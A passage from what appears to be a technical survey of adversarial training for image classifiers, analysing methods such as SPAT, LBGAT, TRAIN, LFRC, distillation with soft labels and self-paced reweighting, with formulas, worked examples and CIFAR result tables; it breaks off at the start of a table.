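The same thing can happen during training. If an attack turns a ship into something close to an aeroplane, adversarial training still labels it "ship". Lee and colleagues argue that this teaches the network to ignore real differences between classes. Their remedy, semantics-preserving adversarial training (SPAT), changes the loss that the training attack maximises to

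$$-(1-s)\log p_y - \frac{s}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y}\log p_k$$

where K is the number of classes and s, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of smoothing. With s = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lee and colleagues say that larger values steer the attack towards pixels that all classes share, so that it erases less of the true class and adds less of any other.

The derivative of this loss suggests a simpler explanation. For the logit of the true class, it is

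$$p_y - (1-s)$$

An attack that increases the loss pushes the true class's logit down only while that class has a probability below 1 − s. With s = 0.2, once the network gives "ship" a probability above 0.8 for an image of a ship, the attack pushes the ship logit up instead. SPAT may preserve what images show partly because it attacks confident predictions less, or even makes them more confident.

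The attack results fit this explanation. A standard model, which is often more than 99% confident, was 80% accurate under a 20-step attack with s = 0.01. At s = 1, training broke down, and the resulting network was 32.4% accurate on unchanged images and 0% accurate under attack.

At moderate values, SPAT gives small gains. The next table shows accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES and with MART, a method that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong. The last column shows accuracy under a PGD attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

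| Dataset | Method | Unchanged | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 86.0% | 57.3% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with SPAT | 84.6% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 83.7% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART with SPAT | 81.9% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.1% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with SPAT | 55.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 58.6% | 34.1% | 30.2% |
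| CIFAR-100 | MART with SPAT | 60.3% | 34.7% | 30.9% |

In a separate test, the best value of s rose with the training budget, from 0 at 4/255 to 0.2 at 8/255 and 0.4 at 16/255. This pattern would be expected if larger perturbations do more damage to what the image shows, but any method that weakens a very strong attack might produce it too. Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether SPAT changes which wrong classes the network predicts.

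### Real changes that robust models ignore

A robust model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when a small change has altered the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example. If O(x) is the label people give and f(x) is the model's prediction, it is an image x* within ε of x for which

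$$f(x^*) = f(x) = O(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x)$$

and people still see a valid class in x*. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to x that gives people a different class. If a model keeps the same answer for every change up to some ε larger than ε*, it must be wrong about at least one of those images. Adversarial training with such a budget rewards exactly this error.

To find examples on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, found the training image of another digit that was most similar after small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to be closer to it, within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The table covers only the images that people labelled as a different digit, and shows how often each model gave that new label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

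| Limit on the change | Images | Standard | Trained with ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | Trained with ℓ2, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 55 | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The standard model did best in every row, although some rows contain few images. Only the 0% figure is a failure within the limit used in training. Robust models trained with smaller budgets, even below 0.1, also did worse than the standard model, so the problem is not confined to extreme training settings.

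A mathematical guarantee does not prevent this failure. One model had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set for any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 of the automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when people see a different digit.

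Networks can learn this behaviour because MNIST contains few unusual digits. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, even under large perturbations, but it does not define an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the robust models agree with people more often, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the standard model.

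These budgets are about ten times the usual 0.03 for CIFAR-10, so the results do not carry over directly. But even at the usual budget, Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 attacked images, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, that no longer fit their labels. A model with perfect robust accuracy would have to give all 727 their old labels. A sensible answer can therefore lower a model's robust accuracy, and an answer that people would reject can raise it.

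Yeats and colleagues extended this to natural photographs using images generated by diffusion models. Across 10,000 training images, robust models were less confident about those with a nearby version in another class. The distance to that version explained 39% of the variation in robust models' confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN.

On SVHN, adversarial training collapsed at ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 or more. Many SVHN images had a version in another class at a distance of about 1. Perturbing both versions by 0.5 can produce the same image, which then has two conflicting training labels. Images in the dataset may be much further apart than this, as Terzi and colleagues pointed out for the usual budgets, but a version of an image that is not in the dataset can still be close to it.

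But no people labelled these images. Yeats and colleagues checked the images' quality by testing whether a standard classifier recognised the new class, which favours standard models when they are later compared with robust ones. They also found by inspection that the method sometimes failed on SVHN. The human labels collected by Tramèr and colleagues are stronger evidence that robust models miss real changes, but those labels are for digits, which have no superclasses, so the errors cannot be classed as mild or severe in meaning.

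### Confident labels for noise

Networks confidently classify some images that people would not label at all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all images that a network assigns to a chosen class with probability above 0.9. To sample from this set for "cat", they start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the cat probability until it passes 0.9.

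They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give d = 3, but variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only about 1.4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so d can be at most 3,072.

| Images | Participation ratio |
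|---|---|
| Confidently labelled by a standard network | About 3,060 |
| Confidently labelled by the most robust networks | About 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | About 10 |

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy generally had lower ratios, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues call the remaining gap "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" images fill nearly all of image space, every photograph of a truck has a "cat" image nearby.

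Samples for an adversarially trained network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise. For a network with 71%, people could recognise some horses, dogs and deer, but samples of most other classes looked like noise. Recognisable samples came only from classes with low ratios, such as 80 for deer.

The size of the gap partly reflects how far the search had to move, not just the shape of the whole set. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072 before the search begins. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. Robust models are also less confident in general, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 is stricter for them than for standard models.

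Even with these limits, the results show that highly robust networks confidently name objects in images where people see none. This clearly differs from human judgement, but it is not evidence that a network has lost the relation between cats and dogs, because "cat" and "truck" are equally wrong when the image contains neither.

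## Keeping class relations with a standard model or soft labels

If adversarial training weakens class relations, another model might supply them. Researchers have tried copying a standard model's logits, copying how similar its features are for different images, and replacing one-hot labels with a teacher's probabilities. These methods often raise accuracy, in one case by almost nine points on unchanged images. But the published results are nearly all accuracies, which don't show whether the remaining errors are more sensible. Abreu and colleagues did measure this for their staged training. Some of the gains may also come from less confident training targets rather than from class relations.

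### Copying a standard model's logits

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train a robust model to give an attacked image the same logits that a standard model gives the unchanged image. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, the loss of this method (LBGAT) is

$$L_{CE}(f'(x'), y) + \gamma \, \|z'(x') - z(x)\|_2$$

where x′ is the attacked image, z′ the robust model's logits, z the standard model's logits, and γ a weight.

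Unlike cross-entropy, the second term depends on which wrong class's logit rises. Suppose the standard model gives a cat image logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog, −1 for car and −2 for truck. Under attack, one robust model gives 2, 3, −1 and −2, so it predicts dog. Another gives 2, −2, −1 and 3, so it predicts truck. Cross-entropy is 1.33 in both cases, but the distance from the standard model's logits is 1.4 for the first model and 6.5 for the second. LBGAT therefore penalises the semantic error, predicting truck, much more, as long as the standard model ranks dog above truck.

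Cui and colleagues state that they want the robust model to inherit the standard model's decision boundary, and they present the benefits as better accuracy and robustness. The method may plausibly also make errors less severe, but accuracy does not measure how severe errors are.

LBGAT trains the standard model and the adversarially trained model together, and they affect each other. Mi and colleagues object that attacked images can then harm the standard model too. They add that keeping the standard model independent makes LBGAT hard to optimise, because the two models differ so much.

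### Copying which images are neighbours

The method of Mi and colleagues, called TRAIN, copies relations between images instead of logits. For every pair of images in a training batch, it starts from the cosine distance between their features:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\|f_i\| \, \|f_j\|}$$

It then turns the distances from image j into probabilities that each other image i is its neighbour:

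$$p_{i|j} = \frac{2 - (d_{ij} - \rho_j)}{\sum_{k \ne j} \left(2 - (d_{kj} - \rho_j)\right)}$$

Here ρ_j is the distance from image j to its nearest neighbour. (The denominator in the paper has slightly different indices. This version makes the probabilities for each image add up to 1.) The standard model's features of unchanged images give p, and the robust model's features of attacked images give q by the same formula. The training loss adds a penalty, with weight λ, for differences between the two:

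$$L_{TP} = \sum_{i,j} \left[ p_{i|j} \log \frac{p_{i|j}}{q_{i|j}} + (1 - p_{i|j}) \log \frac{1 - p_{i|j}}{1 - q_{i|j}} \right]$$

This example uses a batch of three images: a cat, a dog and a truck. The table shows the calculation for the cat's neighbours, with one standard model and three possible robust models.

| Model | Cosine, cat–dog | Cosine, cat–truck | Probability of dog | Probability of truck | Penalty |
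|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | – |
| Robust A | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Robust B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Robust C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

For the standard model, the distances are 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the smaller one leaves 0 and 0.6, so the weights are 2 and 1.4, and the probability of dog is 2/3.4, or 0.59. Model A has no penalty even though both its cosines are lower, because subtracting ρ_j cancels any change that shifts all the distances by the same amount. Model B has lost the difference between dog and truck, and model C has reversed it. The full penalty also includes the neighbours of the dog and the truck.

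TRAIN could in principle preserve class relations, especially on CIFAR-100. In a batch of 128 images, each image has on average about one other image from its own class and about five from the other four classes in its superclass, so the penalty mostly compares similarities between classes. However, the neighbour probabilities are fairly flat because the last-layer features of these networks are usually non-negative. All the cosines are then between 0 and 1, and the nearest image can be at most twice as likely a neighbour as the furthest.

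The penalty updates only the robust model. If it also updated the standard model, training could reduce the penalty by making the standard model's arrangement more like the robust model's, which would make the standard model a worse reference. The standard model therefore learns only from cross-entropy on unchanged images.

### What TRAIN and LBGAT gain

Mi and colleagues combined both methods with TRADES. The robust models are WideResNet-34-10 networks, PGD-20 is a 20-step attack, and ε is 0.031.

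| Dataset | Training | Unchanged | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 77.39% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.50% | 30.93% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with LBGAT | 60.43% | 35.50% | 29.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with TRAIN | 65.28% | 33.97% | 28.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.46% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.42% | 56.59% | 51.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with LBGAT | 81.98% | 57.78% | 53.14% |
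| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with TRAIN | 87.30% | 58.20% | 53.09% |

On CIFAR-100, TRAIN recovers 8.8 of the 20.9 accuracy points that TRADES loses on unchanged images, and it improves robust accuracy. LBGAT is more accurate than TRAIN under attack on CIFAR-100 but recovers less accuracy on unchanged images, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers that accuracy. TRAIN adds only about 3% to the training time of TRADES.

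The CIFAR-100 gain is probably a little smaller than it appears in the table, because the TRADES and LBGAT rows come from the LBGAT paper. When Mi and colleagues ran their own code with λ set to zero, accuracy was 57.99% on unchanged images and 31.53% under PGD-20. TRAIN gains 7.3 and 2.4 points over that baseline. Accuracy on unchanged images rose with each increase in λ, reaching 66.40% at the largest value.

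None of these results measures which wrong classes the models predict. TRAIN greatly improves the topology score, but that score does not depend on which wrong classes are nearby. On CIFAR-100, TRAIN reduces errors on unchanged images from 43.5 to 34.7 per 100, so it also reduces the number of severe errors unless their share of all errors rises by more than a quarter.

### Where the gain comes from

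Mi and colleagues tested several alternatives to TRAIN that help show whether it works only as regularisation, in which case almost any extra constraint on the features would reduce overfitting. The table shows CIFAR-100 results with ordinary adversarial training instead of TRADES.

| Added to adversarial training | Unchanged | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.44% | 28.06% |
| Contrastive loss based on labels | 57.18% | 29.31% |
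| Standard model's exact distances | 64.00% | 28.32% |
| TRAIN, with the penalty also updating the standard model | 62.10% | 29.43% |
| TRAIN, with a standard model trained in advance | 65.15% | 28.00% |
| TRAIN | 66.39% | 29.88% |

The contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, without using a standard model. It regularises the features but contains no information about which classes are similar. It lowered accuracy on unchanged images, while all four methods that used a standard model raised it. This suggests that the standard model helps with unchanged images, although the contrastive method also differs from TRAIN in other ways.

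The gain in robustness seems to depend less on accurate class relations than on the standard and adversarially trained models staying close together during training, which Mi and colleagues say makes the penalty easier to optimise. The gain disappears when the standard model is trained in advance, even though such a model should contain class relations at least as good as those of a model still in training. Most of the gain remains when the penalty also updates the standard model, which makes it a worse reference.

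Even the gain on unchanged images may not come from relations between classes, because the penalty also copies how the standard model arranges images within each class. Replacing every similarity between two classes with the same average value would remove the class relations but keep the arrangement within each class. The ablations do not include this test.

### Matching relations within one model

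A network can also serve as its own reference. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, observed that a robust model's features cluster more clearly by class for unchanged images than for attacked ones. Their method, LFRC, computes the cosine between every pair of images in a batch of B images, once for the unchanged versions (M) and once for the attacked ones (M′). It then penalises the differences:

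$$L_{LFRC} = \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{i,j} e^{|M'_{ij} - M_{ij}|}$$

If the cosine between a cat and a dog falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under attack, that pair contributes e^0.3, or 1.35. If the cosine between the cat and a truck rises from 0 to 0.5, that pair contributes e^0.5, or 1.65. A pair whose cosine does not change contributes 1.

This keeps the relations consistent but does not make them correct. If the network treats dogs and trucks as equally similar to cats both before and after the attack, the penalty is at its minimum. TRAIN, which takes its reference from a separate standard model, would penalise that network.

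The next table shows LFRC's effect on a ResNet-18, at the checkpoint with the best robustness.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.30% | 46.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with LFRC | 82.44% | 47.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 81.86% | 48.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with LFRC | 82.43% | 49.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 57.05% | 22.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial with LFRC | 55.71% | 23.65% |
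| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 54.02% | 23.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with LFRC | 55.85% | 24.55% |

Robust accuracy rises by about one point in every case, but adding LFRC to ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged images. TRAIN's larger gains on unchanged images fit the idea that a standard model supplies information that a robust model lacks, though TRAIN used larger networks.

Liu and colleagues also found that batches with larger differences between M and M′ lost more accuracy under attack, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.49. These correlations do not show that changed relations cause the errors, since a successful attack changes both the features and the prediction. Liu and colleagues too report accuracy but not how severe the errors are.

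### Soft labels

A soft label can carry class relations without any comparison of features. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. Researchers often spread these probabilities out by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. Label smoothing needs no teacher, because it gives every wrong class the same small probability. The table shows possible targets for the cat image with logits 3, 2, −1 and −2.

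| Target | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed label | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Teacher, T = 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The second and third targets give "cat" the same probability, but only the teacher's target gives dog a higher probability than truck. Comparing students trained on these two kinds of target would show how much the class relations matter. Raising the temperature gives the wrong classes more probability but also makes their probabilities more equal. Dog gets about 54 times as much probability as truck at T = 1, but only 2.2 times as much at T = 5.

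Wei and colleagues describe one common way to use distillation in adversarial training:

$$(1 - \lambda) \, L_{CE}(f(x+\delta), y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_T(x+\delta) \,\|\, g_T(x+\delta)\right)$$

where f is the student, g the teacher, and the subscript T marks probabilities softened by the temperature. Both models see the attacked image.

In ordinary adversarial training, CAS, which measures how much a network relies on shared features, fell sharply between the best checkpoint and the last. With distillation, Wei and colleagues found no large gap in CAS between the two checkpoints and no significant difference between the full matrices. They conclude that the teacher captures shared features and produces more precise labels, which keep the student from dropping those features. They use this to explain why soft labels reduce robust overfitting. In an earlier study they cite, soft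 labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

This is the only evidence for any of these methods that is based directly on features shared between classes, but it does not show that the student's errors are milder, because CAS also counts features shared by dissimilar classes, such as cats and trucks. A soft label of any kind stops penalising the network for giving some probability to wrong classes, so it could keep CAS high even if it contains no information about which classes are alike. Wei and colleagues' supporting theorem is about label smoothing, which treats all wrong classes equally.

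Other papers assume the benefit without testing it. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state that soft labels contain information about the relationships between classes, giving the example of a five-class target of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, but they report only accuracy. On CIFAR-100, their student was 61.1% accurate on unchanged images and 23.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.6% and 20.9% after ordinary adversarial training. They also used a new attack in training, so soft labels may not explain the whole gain.

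### Standard teachers and small networks

Researchers have disagreed about whether a standard model makes a good teacher. LBGAT uses one, but the papers on three other distillation methods (ARD, IAD and RSLAD) advise against it and use a large robust model. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) propose that the answer depends on the size of the student. They tested all four methods with a standard teacher, as well as LTD, which was designed for a standard teacher with softened outputs. The first row of the table shows ordinary adversarial training, without a teacher.

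| Method | WideResNet-34-10, unchanged | WideResNet-34-10, PGD | ResNet-18, unchanged | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65% | 60.65% | 79.82% | 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% | 58.80% | 80.85% | 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% | 59.64% | 77.85% | 45.80% |

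With every method, a standard teacher raised robust accuracy for the larger network and lowered it for the smaller one. Zhou and Pei conclude that a standard model gives correct guidance that is too hard for a small robust network to follow. But Mi and colleagues found that TRAIN raised a small MobileNetV3 network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 38.4% to 43.6% on unchanged images and from 17.9% to 18.5% under PGD-20. Neighbour relations may be easier for a small network to copy than exact outputs.

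Zhou and Pei explain the guidance with a model in which every class has two features of its own, such as wheels and headlights for cars. Suppose 60% of images show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. Standard training learns both, because classifying the images that lack the first feature requires the second.

Adversarial training may teach a network only one feature. When a network first learns a feature, its weights also respond slightly to many unrelated patterns, which an attacker can exploit. With the values that Zhou and Pei choose, learning a second feature raises the probability of the true class from 0 to 0.20 for attacked images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 for those that show both. Since images with both features are three times as common, the average probability of the true class falls by about 0.15. Adversarial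 training therefore does not push the network to learn the second feature, though a standard teacher's outputs can.

In this account, every feature belongs to a single class, and the teacher helps by passing on more features of each class rather than relations between classes. A standard teacher could therefore raise accuracy even if the student did not learn that cats are more like dogs than like trucks.

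Zhou and Pei try to make learning easier by starting the student from the standard model's weights and softening the teacher's outputs. Their method, CKTAT, was 83.5% accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 51.9% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 82.4% and 48.7% for TRADES. Removing the teacher's labels lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points on unchanged images and 1.5 points under PGD. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 had a larger effect on robustness, increasing accuracy under PGD from 53.4% to 56.8%. The higher temperature makes the labels less confident and the probabilities of the wrong classes more equal, so this gain could come from regularisation.

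### Why robust teachers can fail

Choosing a more robust teacher does not reliably help either. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four robust teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy, AutoAttack | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 56.9% | 1.91 | 55.5% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 1.58 | 53.5% |
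| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 0.87 | 44.4% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 0.20 | 41.9% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. How uncertain a teacher is on images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly predicts how robust the student becomes. To find these unlearnable images, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and used each network's most robust checkpoint. For a ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 training images were misclassified by all 60 networks under attack. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was only 1,559, so whether an image is learnable depends partly on the student.

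Their theory uses two classes. Write s for the student's score for the true class and t for the probability that the teacher gives that class. The derivative of the distillation loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sigma(s) - t$$

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) is the student's own probability. If the student cannot detect the feature that identifies an image, s stays near 0 and σ(s) near 0.5. A confident teacher (t close to 1) makes the derivative about −0.5, so training keeps pushing the score up. The student can raise it only by memorising random details of that image, and an attacker can then exploit the memorised details on other images. A teacher with t = 0.5 makes the derivative zero, so there is nothing to memorise. One-hot labels behave like the confident teacher, which is how Lee and Chung explain robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

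Their experiments support this. When they randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels, but shuffling the same number of labels among learnable images seriously harmed it. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points with a low-entropy teacher and only 0.5 points with a high-entropy one. At ε = 2/255, where only 38 images were unlearnable, the four teachers' students differed by less than two points.

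This gives a rival explanation for the success of soft labels. The theory has only two classes, so it has no class relations to preserve, because there is no third class that could be more or less similar. Wei and colleagues note that shared features cannot affect the result when there are only two classes.

The best teacher's labels also carry only limited detail about class relations on the hardest images. Their entropy there is 1.91, about the same as for an even choice among six or seven classes. For comparison, six equally likely animals have an entropy of 1.79, and ten equally likely classes have 2.30. The labels might still separate animals from vehicles, but they cannot strongly favour one or two similar classes. On easier images, the same teacher may give more detail.

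The two explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same thing. Lee and Chung used checkpoints from one training run as teachers for new students. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, and the last one made it worse. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the best checkpoint also relied more on shared features. Softening the last checkpoint's outputs to match the best checkpoint's uncertainty would help show which difference matters.

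The most successful teacher in the table comes from LTD, so it was itself trained on a standard model's softened outputs. This fits both accounts, because the teacher may have passed on class relations from that standard model or only a tendency toward low confidence.

### Testing relations against regularisation

Changing the labels can help even when the change contains no information about which classes are similar. Amerehi and Healy added outputs to an ImageNet network for the transformations applied to each training image, and moved 3% of the target probability to these outputs. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this lowered the error rate on unchanged images from 32.2% to 26.7%, and the rate under a 40-step PGD attack from 70.3% to 32.7%.

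The second figure probably overstates the network's robustness. It implies that the attack fools the network on only about six more images in 100, but the network was not tested with AutoAttack or any other attack that could reveal whether the extra outputs only make PGD less effective. The gain on unchanged images does not depend on the attack, and it shows that better accuracy after changing the labels is weak evidence that class relations are preserved.

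A more direct test would be to shuffle the probabilities that a teacher's labels give to the wrong classes. A target of 0.72 for cat, 0.26 for dog, 0.01 for car and 0.005 for truck might become 0.72, 0.005, 0.26 and 0.01, with a new random order for each image. This keeps the confidence and entropy the same, but the labels no longer favour similar classes. If a student trained on shuffled labels were as accurate as one trained on the originals, regularisation would explain the gain in accuracy. Comparing how many of each student's errors stay within the right superclass would then show whether the original labels made the errors more sensible.

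## Methods that push similar classes apart

Some researchers treat similarity between classes as a weakness. If most successful attacks on dog images make the classifier predict "cat", moving those two classes apart should prevent more errors than separating dogs from trucks, and training that preserves their similarity may leave the classifier vulnerable to these attacks. Methods built on this idea raise robust accuracy, though the gains under AutoAttack are small on balanced datasets. They could also make the remaining errors more likely to fall in unrelated classes, but the published studies barely test this.

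### Why attacks lean towards similar classes

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD. The network classified almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get about 11% of them.

Robust models also mostly confuse similar classes, and they are less accurate on those classes. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ship images but only 21.2% of attacked cat images.

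Hou and colleagues explain the pattern with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an image of class y, the gradient with respect to the last-layer features is

$$\sum_{k \neq y} p_k \, (w_k - w_y)$$

An attack that follows this gradient moves the features towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. The earlier cat image had probabilities of 0.264 for dog, 0.013 for car and 0.005 for truck. Dog accounts for 94% of their total, so the attack moves the features almost entirely towards dog, even though it is untargeted.

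The published formula leaves out w_y, on the assumption that the network gives the true class a probability of 1. But then the other probabilities and the gradient would all be zero. The full formula above supports the same conclusion.

A wrong class could also have a high probability because its weight vector is long, rather than because it resembles the true class. Hou and colleagues checked this in three standard networks and found that the lengths of the ten classes' weight vectors differed by less than 8%. The differences in probability therefore come mainly from the angles between the features and the weight vectors.

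### Raising the loss on similar pairs

Their method, self-paced adversarial training, gives more weight to the wrong classes that an image currently resembles. It scales each class's weights to length 1 and the features to a fixed length s, so that the logit of class k is s cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the features and that class's weights. It then multiplies each logit by a factor:

$$g_y = 1 - \cos\theta_y + \beta, \qquad g_k = \cos\theta_k + \beta \quad (k \neq y)$$

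The table gives a worked example for an image of a cat, with s = 5 and β = 0.2, the values used for a ResNet-18. The last two rows show how strongly the loss pushes the features away from each wrong class, measured by the derivative of the loss with respect to the cosine, with the factors held fixed.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary logit | 4 | 3 | 0 |
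| Factor | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New logit | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Push, ordinary loss | – | 1.33 | 0.07 |
| Push, self-paced loss | – | 2.60 | 0.06 |

The push away from dog doubles, while the push away from truck falls slightly. Hou and colleagues describe the ideal result as a cosine of 1 with the true class and 0 with every other class. A network that reached this ideal would treat dogs and trucks as equally unlike cats. The formula also moves very distant classes toward this ideal, because the factor turns negative below a cosine of −0.2 and the loss then pulls the class closer.

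The second part of the method does the opposite. Hou and colleagues reason that an image and its attacked version should have the same near and far classes, so they add a penalty to a TRADES-style KL term:

$$\sum_k \left[ f_k(x) \log \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x+\delta)} \right]^2$$

If an attack on the cat image lowers the probability of cat to 0.50 and raises dog to 0.45, car to 0.03 and truck to 0.02, this penalty is 0.09. If the attack instead raises truck to 0.45 and dog to 0.02, the penalty is 0.53. Like the KL term in TRADES, this penalty punishes the shift towards truck much more heavily than the shift towards dog.

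An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the two parts.

| Extra weight on similar classes | Consistency penalty | Unchanged | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 83.33% | 54.58% |
| Yes | No | 84.01% | 56.14% |
| No | Yes | 82.49% | 58.74% |
| Yes | Yes | 84.26% | 59.56% |

Giving similar classes extra weight to push them apart adds 1.6 points of robust accuracy by itself, and the consistency penalty, which preserves relations between classes, adds 4.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from the penalty, but only the extra weight helps with unchanged images.

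Both contributions may be smaller than they look, because the ablation tested only against PGD. The next table compares the full method with TRADES under stronger attacks.

| Network | Training | Unchanged | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.12% | 50.21% | 47.32% |
| ResNet-18 | Self-paced | 84.08% | 58.11% | 48.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
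| WideResNet-34-10 | Self-paced | 85.13% | 60.44% | 54.92% |

Gains of 7.9 and 5.6 points under PGD shrink to 0.8 and 1.5 under AutoAttack.

Hou and colleagues also report that their network labels 30.6% of attacked dog images as cats. They compare this with the standard network, which misclassifies nearly every attacked image. If the new network misclassifies 60% of attacked dog images, "cat" makes up 51% of those errors, about the same share as for the standard network. A comparison with ordinary adversarial training would show whether the method changes which wrong labels the network gives, but the paper does not include one.

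### Removing the direction of the nearest neighbour

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) acts on single images instead of classes. It reports that, in the features of an adversarially trained digit classifier, an image's nearest neighbours from other digits mostly belonged to a single digit. For a 5, these neighbours were mostly 8s.

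For each attacked image in a training batch, their method finds the closest image of another class. It then subtracts the part of the image's feature vector z that points in the direction of this neighbour, n. With a strength λ, this is

$$\tilde{z} = z - \lambda \, \frac{z \cdot n}{\|n\|^2} \, n$$

If a cat has features z = (3, 1) and the nearest dog has n = (2, 2), then z · n and ‖n‖² are both 8. With λ = 1, the method subtracts (2, 2) from z and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to n. The network must now classify the cat without the part it shared with the dog, which encourages it to develop features that only cats have.

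The formula printed in the paper is different. It subtracts a multiple of z itself:

$$\tilde{z} = z - \lambda \, \frac{z \cdot n}{\|z\|^2} \, z$$

In the example this gives (0.6, 0.2), which is shorter than z but points in the same direction, so the angle between the cat and the dog is no larger. The theoretical argument also depends on this shrinking, which Singh and colleagues show makes the last layer less sensitive to changes in its input. But they use λ = 0.001, so the reduction is only about 0.1% when the image and its neighbour have similar features.

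The next table compares the method with TRADES and with MART, the method it builds on, using a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
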